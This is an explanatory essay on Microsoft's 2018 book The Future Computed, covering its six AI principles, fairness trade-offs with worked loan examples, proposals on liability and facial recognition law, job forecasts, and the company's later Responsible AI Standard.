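# The Future Computed: Microsoft's 2018 Book on AI Principles, Law and Work

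## What is The Future Computed, and what do its six principles say?

Microsoft released *The Future Computed: Artificial Intelligence and its role in society* on 17 January 2018. The book is about 150 pages long and covers the ethics of AI, the law that should govern it and its effects on work. The title page lists Microsoft as the author. Brad Smith, then the company's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group, signed the foreword. They said in their release announcement that their teams had written the rest together, and the acknowledgements name 38 contributors. The book is therefore a statement of company policy. Smith said in a launch interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* that technology companies had been discussing these questions mostly among themselves, and that Microsoft wanted to widen the conversation.

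The first of the three chapters describes AI and how Microsoft uses it, such as in software that outlines tumours on medical scans and a phone app that tells blind users what is around them. The second sets out six ethical principles, then discusses law. The third and longest covers jobs, skills and the protection of workers.

Microsoft defined AI as "a set of technologies that enable computers to perceive, learn, reason" and help with decisions. It listed vision, speech, language and "knowledge", meaning the ability to connect facts, as when a search for a film also brings up its actors' other films. It cited benchmarks as evidence of progress. In 2015 its researchers announced that a system matched people at identifying objects in a standard set of images, and in 2017 that another transcribed recorded speech as accurately as professionals, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. Microsoft acknowledged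 that computers still had trouble with noisy rooms and unfamiliar accents, and that most progress had come on "narrow tasks" such as playing a game or predicting traffic. The principles fit this description of AI, since nearly all their examples concern a system that produces a score, label or recommendation for a person to act on.

### From Nadella's essay to the six principles

In June 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed an earlier list of six goals for the industry to debate. They appeared in his essay "The Partnership of the Future" in the online magazine Slate, as ASU News' *In the news* (2016) noted, and MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reprinted them in full. Microsoft had apologised that March for Tay, a chatbot that posted racial slurs on Twitter, and 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard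 against bias'* placed the essay among a series of reports about race and gender bias in search engines and photo apps. In July 2017 Shum and other executives added detail to the goals, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans*. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020), the 2016 principles "evolved into the six" in the book.

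| Principle in the 2018 book | Nearest point in Nadella's 2016 essay |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guard against bias, through representative research |
| Reliability and safety | No separate point; a call to design "for the expected and the unexpected" |
| Privacy and security | "Intelligent privacy"; security only in the lead-in to the list |
| Inclusiveness | Diverse participation in design, as part of the point on dignity |
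| Transparency | Transparency: "intelligible machines" |
| Accountability | Algorithmic accountability, so that people can undo unintended harm |
| No separate principle | Assist humanity and respect human autonomy |
| No separate principle | Maximise efficiency without destroying people's dignity |

The main addition is reliability and safety, which Nadella's essay had mentioned only in passing. The book also makes security part of a principle, whereas the essay had raised it in the introduction, and it defines inclusiveness more specifically, chiefly as access for people with disabilities. Assisting humanity is no longer on the list, though it remains a general theme of the book, as "amplifying human ingenuity". Dignity was also dropped, along with Nadella's statement that the tech industry "should not dictate the values and virtues of this future", which had placed a limit on Microsoft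 itself.

Accountability also changed meaning. In 2016 it was a property of the technology, which had to let people reverse the damage, and in 2018 it became a duty of the people who design and deploy a system. The 2018 version makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a failure, but a company can satisfy it without making the failure reversible. Nadella had also listed qualities that people would need, which Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)* gives as empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. The 2018 principles apply only to AI systems and the people who make and use them, though the foreword and third chapter discuss education at length.

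### What each principle demands

**Fairness.** AI systems should treat everyone fairly and should not "affect similarly situated groups of people in different ways". For example, two loan applicants with the same finances should get the same recommendation. Microsoft identified several ways this can go wrong. The training data may leave people out, so a face recognition system trained only on adults may fail on children. The data may also accurately reflect an unfair world. Microsoft imagined a system for screening job applicants that learns from public employment records that most software developers are male, and then favours men even though the employer wants a more diverse staff. This goes beyond Nadella's essay, where the only remedy for bias was representative research.

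The remaining danger is that people misread the output, which the book illustrates with a bank. Suppose 100 applicants each receive the score "70 percent likely to default", and the score is accurate in the sense Microsoft intended. If the bank lends to all of them, 70 default and 30 repay. A loan officer who reads the score as simply "bad credit risk" and refuses everyone turns away 30 people who would have repaid. Microsoft proposed training loan officers in what such scores mean, so that they add "sound human judgment" to the prediction.

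The arithmetic is right, but the diagnosis is doubtful. An officer who understood the score perfectly might still refuse all 100 applicants, because with 30 repaying and 70 defaulting, lending to the whole group is profitable only if the profit on a repaid loan is more than two and a third times the loss on a default. The officer can't use the score to pick out the 30, since all 100 have the same one. Judgment helps only if the officer knows something about an applicant that the model does not, such as a new job. Otherwise the 30 lose out because they resemble people who default, however well the bank trains its staff.

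**Reliability and safety.** Systems should work as intended in normal conditions, in unexpected ones and under attack. Microsoft's simple example is a system for finding misplaced objects that may do badly in poor light, so its designers should test it in poor light as well as in typical conditions. In a harder case, from real research, a model built to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital learned that patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated those patients faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that followed the model might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

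The two faults call for different safeguards. A test in a dark room exposes the first, but a test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the second, because the model's prediction would have stayed accurate as long as doctors ignored it. Someone with medical knowledge had to see what the model had learned and recognise that it was absurd. Microsoft therefore called for subject experts to help design and operate systems, along with audits, ways for users to report problems, and a review of when a system should request human help.

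**Privacy and security.** Systems should comply with privacy law, give people control over the use of their data and protect that data from theft. The book argues for this on practical grounds, since people who do not trust a system will withhold the data it needs. Microsoft put much of its hope in technical methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any single person, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted. The book gives no example of a failure for this principle, although it had the strongest legal backing of the six because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was about to apply.

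The **inclusiveness** principle says that AI systems should "empower everyone and engage people". Microsoft was thinking mainly of the billion people in the world with disabilities, and cited live captions, image recognition and predictive text as existing aids. It asked designers to look for barriers that unintentionally exclude people. The same passage recommends that digital assistants show "emotional intelligence", which has more to do with making a product pleasant than with inclusion.

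Under the **transparency** principle, people should be able to understand how a system reaches decisions that affect their lives. Microsoft asked designers to describe a system's main elements clearly and to consider whether a simpler model could replace one that nobody can explain. It rejected publishing the algorithm as a solution because readers would learn very little from the inner workings of a deep neural network.

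Under the **accountability** principle, the people who design and deploy a system must answer for how it operates. Microsoft suggested borrowing practices from healthcare and privacy and setting up internal review boards, such as its own new Aether Committee.

Microsoft called transparency and accountability "foundational" to the other four principles. It reasoned that explanations make it easier to notice bias, errors and unintended outcomes. The researchers could correct the pneumonia model's inference about asthma only because they could see it. Similarly, unless somebody can find out what the hiring system rewards, neither a woman it rejects nor the employer can tell whether the rejection was biased. Accountability is also needed, because it makes somebody responsible for fixing the faults that transparency reveals.

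### What "fair" leaves open

Fairness is the first principle on the list and the one with the best-understood gap. Microsoft's examples rest on different ideas of fairness. In the loan example, a good score is what statisticians call calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 70 percent risk of default, 70 percent default. The hiring example concerns selection rates, since the complaint is that too few women get through. An endnote to the hiring example cites the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and that dispute was about error rates.

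A small example shows how these ideas differ. A bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups as either 80 percent or 20 percent likely to default, and refuses everyone with the higher score. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the groups differ in their base rate, the share of members who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 80 percent, refused | 50, of whom 40 would default | 20, of whom 16 would default |
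| Scored 20 percent, accepted | 50, of whom 10 default | 80, of whom 16 default |
| Base rate | 50 percent | 32 percent |
| Good payers refused | 10 of 50 (20 percent) | 4 of 68 (6 percent) |
| Defaulters accepted | 10 of 50 (20 percent) | 16 of 32 (50 percent) |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, and the bank applies the same rule to everyone. Yet an applicant who would repay is more than three times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, and an applicant who would default is far more likely to get a loan in group B than in group A. Members of group A can call this discrimination, and the bank can reply that its scores are equally accurate for both groups.

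The conflict does not come from the choice of numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from a short equation. Write p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of refused applicants who really would default. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the bank refuses, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom it accepts. Then:

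FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group B this gives 32/68 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot match on both error rates. Suppose the bank found a better score that brought both of group B's error rates to 20 percent, the same as group A's. It would then refuse about 26 future defaulters and 14 good payers in group B, so only 65 percent of its refusals there would be correct, compared with 80 percent in group A.

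Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores in general. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, that good payers have the same average score in every group, and that defaulters do too. In the example, good payers average 32 percent in group A and about 24 percent in group B. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including scoring by a person.

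COMPAS was a current example of this conflict. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce some imbalance in the errors. Both mathematical results were public before Microsoft's book came out, but Microsoft cited only the dispute, as evidence that prejudice gets into data. Better data would resolve the conflict only if it made prediction perfect or showed that the base rates were equal. Selection rates can conflict with the other measures too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof by Barocas and colleagues that when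 base rates differ, no two of equal selection, equal error rates and calibration are compatible.

It is debatable how much this matters in practice. The theorems concern exact equality, which practitioners rarely need, according to *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that if an organisation accepts a gap of a few percentage points between groups, many models can come close to equality on several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. The gaps of 14 and 30 points in the loan example would exceed most such tolerances, but a more accurate model might narrow them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) explains why accuracy helps. If a score is calibrated over the whole population, the violations of the different fairness measures, suitably weighted, add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied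 by the difference between a group's share of one outcome and its share of the other. In the loan example, the mean squared error is 0.16, and group A makes up 61 percent of defaulters but 42 percent of good payers, so the total is about 0.03. Adjusting the score without making it more accurate moves unfairness between measures but doesn't reduce this total.

A designer can also avoid the impossibility result if people respond to the rule. When applicants decide whether to repay partly based on how the bank will judge them, base rates are no longer fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a designer can then achieve equal error rates and equal predictive value together.

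The fairness principle is still useful, but a team trying to follow it has to decide which errors matter most, and Microsoft's text doesn't help with that choice. The answer depends on how the system is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a medical screening test with a decision to detain someone. When the test leads only to a second look, missed cases may be the main worry. When the decision is whether to detain someone, a false alarm locks up a person who would have done no harm.

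### Thresholds, conflicts and control

The other principles are just as open-ended. None specifies how high an error rate, or how large a gap between groups, should stop a release. In 2016 Nadella had resisted measurement, telling Quartz that he wanted a "design sensibility" among developers and did not want to "keep a score card". At the book's launch, however, Shum told Axios that Microsoft would ideally have tests that every AI system must pass before it ships, as it already had for accessibility, and added, "But we're not there yet." He also said that nobody had the solution to bias in existing algorithms.

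Microsoft did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, a bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether a lending system treats ethnic groups alike, but a strict reading of privacy would discourage it from collecting that information. Transparency can also conflict with reliability. Microsoft wrote that the "most promising" techniques were often the hardest to explain and advised looking for simpler substitutes, but did not say how much accuracy a hospital, for instance, should give up for a model that its doctors can understand.

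The Future Computed is thinnest on human control of AI. Its second chapter opens by asking how to ensure that AI is fair, how to make it safe and reliable, how to protect privacy, and how people can keep control of machines that grow "increasingly intelligent and powerful". The first three questions lead directly to principles, but the fourth has no principle of its own and is answered only in remarks scattered through the pages on reliability. Those remarks say that people should decide when to deploy a system and whether to keep using it. They also say that developers should work out when a system ought to seek human input in critical situations, and how it should hand over control in a way that is "meaningful and intelligible" to the person taking over. Microsoft named the handover from failing systems as a subject for more research.

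For the narrow systems of 2018, this was a sensible engineering answer. Nadella had told Quartz two years earlier that a model attaches a probability to its output and, when its confidence is low, passes the case to a person, as a customer service bot passes a caller to an agent. This only works if someone or something notices the trouble first. A wrong output with high confidence triggers no handover, and the pneumonia model could well have assigned high confidence to its error about asthma, since its records supported it. The answer also assumes that the machine will give up control when asked and that the person taking over understands the situation well enough to do better. Both assumptions are safe for a loan score but much less safe for the "increasingly intelligent and powerful" machines in the question.

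Nadella's replies in those years were similar. His 2016 essay, in a passage reproduced in Coppock's *Satya Nadella*, quoted the journalist John Markoff's view that questions of control come down to the values of the people building the systems. When asked at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* what would happen if AI got out of hand, he said "It's up to us" and pointed to design principles, according to IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. By February 2023 he was calling runaway AI "a real problem" if it happened, in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). Microsoft's AI division later made control an explicit research aim when its *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* announced a team to study how the most advanced systems "can keep humanity in control".

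## What did the book propose for law and for jobs, and how have the proposals fared?

Microsoft presented the six principles as a first step towards legislation. In the book's foreword, Smith and Shum wrote that the technology would mature, people would agree on the values that should govern it, and developers would work out best practices for living up to those values. Governments could then write rules for everyone. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but "almost certainly less than two decades". Until then existing law would apply, so a bank using AI to assess borrowers would still have to obey credit law, and a hospital using AI would still have to obey medical privacy law.

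### Privacy law as the model

The book took this order, principles first and laws later, from the history of privacy law. In 1973 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published the Fair Information Practices, a short set of principles that included a ban on secret record systems and a right to correct one's own record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, built on them in its 1980 privacy guidelines, which shaped the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 and its successor, the GDPR. The United States passed separate laws for fields such as education, health care and finance. Smith and Shum recalled that full-time privacy lawyers were hard to find in 1998, whereas by 2018 the profession's association had more than 20,000 members. They thought it safe to assume that there would be "AI lawyers" by 2038.

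The real history is less orderly. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, three years before the American principles of 1973, and Congress passed the Privacy Act, which binds federal agencies, only a year after them. The GDPR did not take effect until 45 years after those principles, and the United States still had no general privacy law for companies when the book came out, although Microsoft had asked for one in 2005.

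Critics of settling principles before passing laws say that it favours industry. While the principles are being discussed, companies sell their products under few new duties, and their habits become the "best practices" that lawmakers later inherit. Smith and Shum called the view that ethics alone would be enough "unrealistic and even misguided", because criminals had exploited every earlier technology, from the post to the telegraph to the internet. They also warned against doing nothing for two decades. That is a good answer to people who want no AI law, but a weaker one to the charge of delay, because Microsoft did not say what level of harm, degree of agreement or date should prompt legislators to act.

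### Liability, data and competition

Microsoft wanted courts to keep the negligence standard for injuries caused by AI, under which a maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a diagnostic program missed a tumour, the patient would have to prove that the developer had been careless, for example by skipping a test that competent developers run. Under strict liability, the main alternative, the patient would need to prove only that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

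Microsoft gave three reasons for its choice: AI could bring large benefits, society was already used to automated systems, and much work was under way to reduce the risks. These are reasons to avoid deterring developers, but they do little for the patient, who would need to know how the developer had trained and tested a system that Microsoft concedes, in the pages on transparency, may be hard to explain. By contrast, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively hard.

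Microsoft asked governments to open public datasets to all AI developers and to fund methods for using personal data without identifying anyone. It opposed rigid categories of sensitive information because the same detail, such as a name, is harmless in a company directory but sensitive in an adoption record.

Microsoft also thought that existing competition law could "probably" deal with any concentration of data in a few companies. Regulators would look at mergers that gave one firm data nobody else could match, which Microsoft expected to be rare. A company with so much data had an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with one of Microsoft's own examples, in which pricing algorithms might settle on the same high price without any agreement between the sellers. The law against cartels generally depends on finding an agreement. Microsoft advised competition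 authorities to study the problem.

### The campaign for a facial recognition law

Within six months of the book's publication, Microsoft was asking for legislation on facial recognition. In June 2018 a tweet drew attention to its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was then separating children from their parents at the border. Smith replied in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) that the contract covered email and document systems and involved no facial recognition. He also asked Congress for a bipartisan expert commission on how to regulate the technology. He argued that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors keep selling the technology, and that an elected government should regulate companies rather than have companies regulate the government.

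By December he wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019. Microsoft's *Facial recognition* warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" and published six principles for the company's own facial recognition work. He was now asking for principles and law together, rather than one after the other as in the book. He justified the change by saying that there were enough answers for "good, initial legislation" and that lawmakers could improve it as they learned. That argument applies to much of AI besides facial recognition.

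Congress did not act, and the first statewide facial recognition rules came in March 2020 in Washington, Microsoft's home state. They included much of Smith's list. Microsoft was a key lobbyist for the bill, and the bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, worked for the company when the legislature was not sitting, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president calls Washington state’s new facial recognition law significant breakthrough*.

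| Smith's request in December 2018 | Washington's law of March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Independent tests for accuracy and bias | Vendors must allow them |
| Human review of decisions with serious consequences | Public agencies must provide it |
| A court order for ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies | Police need a warrant, with an exception for emergencies |
| Notices wherever businesses identify customers by face | Outside the law, which covers state and local agencies |

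Even the last request was modest, since a customer who walked past the notice would count as having consented. Smith thought people could shop elsewhere, but that works only if some shops don't use the cameras.

The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, had agreed with Smith about the dangers, but its 2018 reply was titled *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one*. It wanted a moratorium while the communities most at risk decided whether the police should have the technology at all. The group described the first version of the bill, which Microsoft strongly supported, as worse than weak because it undermined existing constitutional protections. The governor then vetoed a task force that would have studied the technology's abuses and accuracy, saying the budget had no money for it, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law*.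 In its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, the group objected that the veto had left the public without a say.

The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for nearly the opposite reasons, according to Biometric Update's *Washington state restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. So the law did restrict the police, who are potential customers for Microsoft's product. But it gave people no right to sue over violations, and it settled how agencies may use facial recognition before the public had debated whether they should. The episode suggests that Microsoft was sincere in asking for regulation and also benefited from helping to write it.

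### From licences to safety standards

OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two months later, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) asked for much stronger rules than the book had. It divided AI into applications, models and data centres. Existing law would mostly be enough for applications, such as lending tools, as in the 2018 book. The most capable models would need a licence from a new government agency. The data centres running them would also have duties, including checking their customers as banks do to prevent money laundering.

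Microsoft also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Operators would have to build in a way to stop the system and test that brake regularly. They could run the system only in a licensed data centre, which would have a second brake. The proposal partly answers the question of human control, which the book had raised without offering a principle, because the second brake does not depend on the AI responding to a command to give up control.

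Licensing restricts developers far more than negligence law does, because they need permission before release. But the proposal suited Microsoft in some ways. Licensing would be harder for a start-up to afford, and Microsoft runs the kind of data centre that would qualify.

Neither the European Union nor California adopted the licence. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses such as social scoring and puts duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit. It came six years after the book, which fits the book's forecast, though the forecast was so broad that it was likely to be right. Europe had also agreed on principles first, in 2019, the same year as the OECD's AI Principles. The Act's drafting gives some support to Microsoft's caution about legislating early. The European Commission wrote its 2021 proposal with specific uses in mind, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose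 models after ChatGPT appeared. But they added them before the Act passed, so starting early did not leave that gap in the final law.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, follows the book's proposed order more closely. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Several companies had begun publishing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023, so the law made an existing practice mandatory after about two years. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

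Smith's emphasis has since shifted several times. In May 2025 Microsoft published his post "Winning the AI race", which shared its title with a Senate hearing where he testified about American competitiveness. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing on child safety or the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). That view is compatible with wanting laws for companies that behave badly, but in 2018 Smith had said that competition could force even responsible companies to choose between their principles and their sales.

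By July, Brad Smith was complaining in an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He meant that companies already faced government intervention but could not tell what it required of them. The remark followed abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*.

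In October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, Smith urged companies and governments to "act with urgency" on safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). He told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI (Constantin, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, 2026). His proposals included mandatory incident reports (Sunil, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, 2026) and an emergency brake for developers (Revell, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, 2026).

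A brake of this kind stops a system that is already going wrong. A government could require one without also requiring pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of stronger models. In 2018, Microsoft came closest to pacing with facial recognition, saying that it was deploying the technology more slowly and had turned away some customers. The book's foreword, by contrast, said that jobs and growth would go to those who embraced AI, not those who resisted it.

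### The forecasts for jobs

The book's third chapter is hopeful about work. Smith and Shum wrote in the foreword that each earlier industrial revolution had created more jobs than it destroyed, and that there were many reasons to expect the same of AI, though nobody could be sure. Their favourite example was the cash machine. Between 1988 and 2004 the average number of tellers in an American bank branch fell from 20 to 13, but because branches were cheaper, banks opened more of them, and the total number of employees rose.

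The estimates that Microsoft quoted are gloomier. A University of Oxford study put 47 percent of US employment at risk from computers, and a World Bank study found that machines could do 57 percent of jobs in OECD countries. Both figures measure what machines might technically be able to do, not future unemployment, since employers may find a machine too expensive or give the worker other tasks. The research firm Forrester predicted that AI would displace 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and create 14.9 million, a net loss of 9.8 million. Microsoft printed both numbers as evidence that AI "will also create new ones" but did not state the net loss.

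The book also misstates a job-loss estimate, which makes the outlook seem better. It says that some estimated a loss of up to 5.1 million jobs "within the next decade", but the World Economic Forum report it cites gave 5.1 million as the net loss over five years.

Smith and Shum's story about the car better shows what a transition can be like. As cars replaced horses, farmers lost their market for hay, which had taken about a quarter of agricultural output. They switched to other crops, prices fell, and the resulting depression spread to rural banks. New jobs also appeared in consumer credit and advertising, but mostly for other people in other places.

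### Training, benefits and pay

Microsoft's main remedy was lifelong training. Schools would teach computer science, a subject in which fewer than one in seven American high schools then offered the Advanced Placement exam. Adults would learn on the job and online. Employers would hire people for specific skills rather than degrees, using a shared vocabulary of skills and credentials that every employer recognised. One model was an 18-week Microsoft course for military veterans, whose graduates had found work at 240 companies. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in this, since it owns LinkedIn, which sells training and recruitment services.

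The chapter then turned to people without a regular employer. Most laws treat a worker either as an employee, with a minimum wage and other protections, or as an independent contractor with few. Microsoft listed a third class, the "independent worker", among several proposals that deserved study. It also described three ways to make benefits portable:

- Employers in an industry pay into a common pool, as construction and film companies do under agreements with unions, and workers keep their health cover and pension as they move between short jobs.
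- A platform collects the money. When a family pays a carer through Care.com, part of the payment funds benefits that the carer keeps when working for another family. Carers who use several platforms can still fall through the gaps.
- A government requires the benefits or sets up a fund. Microsoft recommended pilot schemes, and suggested that American states might act where Congress would not.

The book also raised the question of who would pay for unemployment insurance and pensions if fewer people earned ordinary wages. If a company replaces ten clerks with software, it can produce as much as before without paying payroll taxes on their salaries. Some people had therefore proposed taxing production or another measure of business activity. Microsoft reported the idea without endorsing it.

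Microsoft was more definite about its own conduct. Its policy for on-demand work set a minimum rate of pay, required payment within a week and banned child labour, and the company was writing these terms into its contracts with platforms. The book does not give the minimum rate. It acknowledges that such policies have limited reach and suggests that industry standards could become a basis for legislation. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's remark in 2026 that companies did not need laws to do the right thing on the future of work.

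Microsoft supported these reforms partly by citing a finding that contractors, temporary staff and similar workers had grown from 10 to 16 percent of the American workforce between 2005 and 2015. Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, the economists who reported that finding, concluded in 2019 that the true rise was probably one or two percentage points. The legal status of platform workers still had to be settled, and governments have handled it differently. In 2020, California's voters created something close to a third class of worker by keeping app-based drivers as contractors but guaranteeing them minimum earnings and a health stipend. A 2024 EU directive presumes that platform workers are employees if the platform directs and controls their work.

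### What has happened to work since

No change on the scale of Forrester's forecast was visible by late 2025. In October, the Yale Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed in any unusual way since ChatGPT's release almost three years earlier. But in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found from payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. The two results are compatible, because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national figures. The Stanford team adjusted for shocks that hit whole companies, but causes other than AI, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, are hard to rule out entirely.

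The Stanford finding casts doubt on the book's advice. Microsoft expected technical skills to be the safest ones to learn, and predicted that shops would need web programmers instead of greeters and farms would need data analysts instead of fruit pickers. Yet software development was among the AI-exposed occupations in which young people's employment fell. Training still helps someone whose new skill stays scarce, but a course that takes years is risky if AI is becoming able to do the same work.

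Microsoft's own record is mixed. It cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, but Nadella told staff that July that total headcount was roughly unchanged. The company was therefore also hiring, so the layoffs alone are poor evidence that AI took the jobs. A week after the largest round, Microsoft launched Elevate, which expanded the book's training agenda to a much larger scale. The programme promised schools, colleges and charities $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, and aimed to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. But a count of credentials doesn't measure how many of those people found or kept work.

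The company's executives have also become less reassuring. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of office workers such as lawyers and accountants within 12 to 18 months. That period has not yet ended. Whatever the timing, he was describing replacement, whereas the book's conclusion said that the idea "isn't to replace people with machines".

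His forecast also contradicts the claim on which much of the chapter depends. Microsoft wrote that many jobs would continue to need "uniquely human skills that AI and machines cannot replicate", including creativity, abstract thinking and complex communication. This has proved wrong about what machines can do. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a human and a language model, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research ideas without knowing their origin and judged a model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers.

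Microsoft's own researchers reached a similar result in 2025, when they analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. They found that AI was most applicable to jobs built on language, with interpreters, translators and writers near the top, but cautioned that a tool can be useful in a job without replacing the person who does it. People may also continue to prefer human teachers and nurses, whatever machines can do. That would be a reason to expect some jobs to last, but it differs from the book's reason and gives students much less guidance about what to learn.

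## How did the principles become rules inside Microsoft, and have the rules held?

Microsoft's proposals for law and jobs depended on legislators and other employers, but it could apply the six principles to its own products alone. In the book, Microsoft assigned part of this work to the Aether Committee, a new group of senior leaders from its engineering, research, consulting and legal departments. The committee was to write internal policies and help settle ethical questions about particular products and customers.

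Smith had founded the committee in 2016 with Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research laboratories, who chaired it. According to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website, in 2017 one of the committee's working groups proposed the criteria that Microsoft still uses to decide which projects get extra review. A system counts as a Sensitive Use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of seriously injuring someone, damaging their legal position or life opportunities, or restricting their human rights. The book's loan and hiring systems would qualify because they affect access to credit and work, while a program that finds misplaced objects normally would not.

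Aether was an advisory body that took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and their trade-offs. In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, which also sets the company's rules and prepares staff to follow them. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, leads the office. Aether turned to newer technology, and teams it assembled studied GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot months before their general release. The new office gave Microsoft permanent staff to apply the principles, but the reviewers still worked for the company whose products they reviewed.

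### How the 2022 Standard works

The office's rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft launched the first version internally in autumn 2019. The second, which Microsoft (2022) published in June, divides the six principles into 17 goals, nearly all with numbered requirements. Accountability has five goals, while inclusiveness has one, which only requires teams to follow Microsoft's existing accessibility standards. The two goals for privacy and security also refer teams to other company policies.

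Goal F1, on giving different groups a similar quality of service, draws on a failure. In March 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford reported that speech recognition from five large companies made almost twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones. Microsoft's system did best of the five, but still made about 27 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 15 for white speakers. Microsoft admitted that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more recordings, and wrote the approach into the Standard. Under F1, a team building a speech recogniser would go through these steps:

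1. Name the groups at risk of worse service, including combinations such as older Black women, and check that the data covers them.
2. Choose a measure of performance, then set any minimum level that every group should reach and a maximum gap between groups. The team might accept at most 20 errors per 100 words and a gap of 5.
3. Test the system. With 27 errors for one group and 15 for the other, it would fail on both counts.
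4. Change the data or the design. Suppose this brings the errors down to 18 and 12. Both groups now reach the minimum level, but the gap is 6.
5. Record any "justifiable factors", such as background noise, that explain the remaining gap, and publish the gap for customers.

This supplies the thresholds that the book lacked, but each team chooses its own limits and can release a system that misses them as long as it tells customers. The limits are therefore not the compulsory tests that Shum had wanted. It makes sense for limits to vary, since a misheard word matters more in a hospital than in a game, but a team in a hurry might pick a limit that its product already meets.

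Goal F2 covers systems that help allocate loans, jobs, housing and similar opportunities. It requires a team to set a limit on the difference between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity, and to try to minimise that difference, a choice the book had avoided. In the earlier loan example, where 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B got a loan, the team would have to try to narrow the gap even though the scores are calibrated. The team may again keep a gap that "justifiable factors" explain, but Microsoft gave no examples of such factors for F2. The team and its lawyer have to decide whether group A's higher default rate is one, which leaves much of the original ambiguity unresolved.

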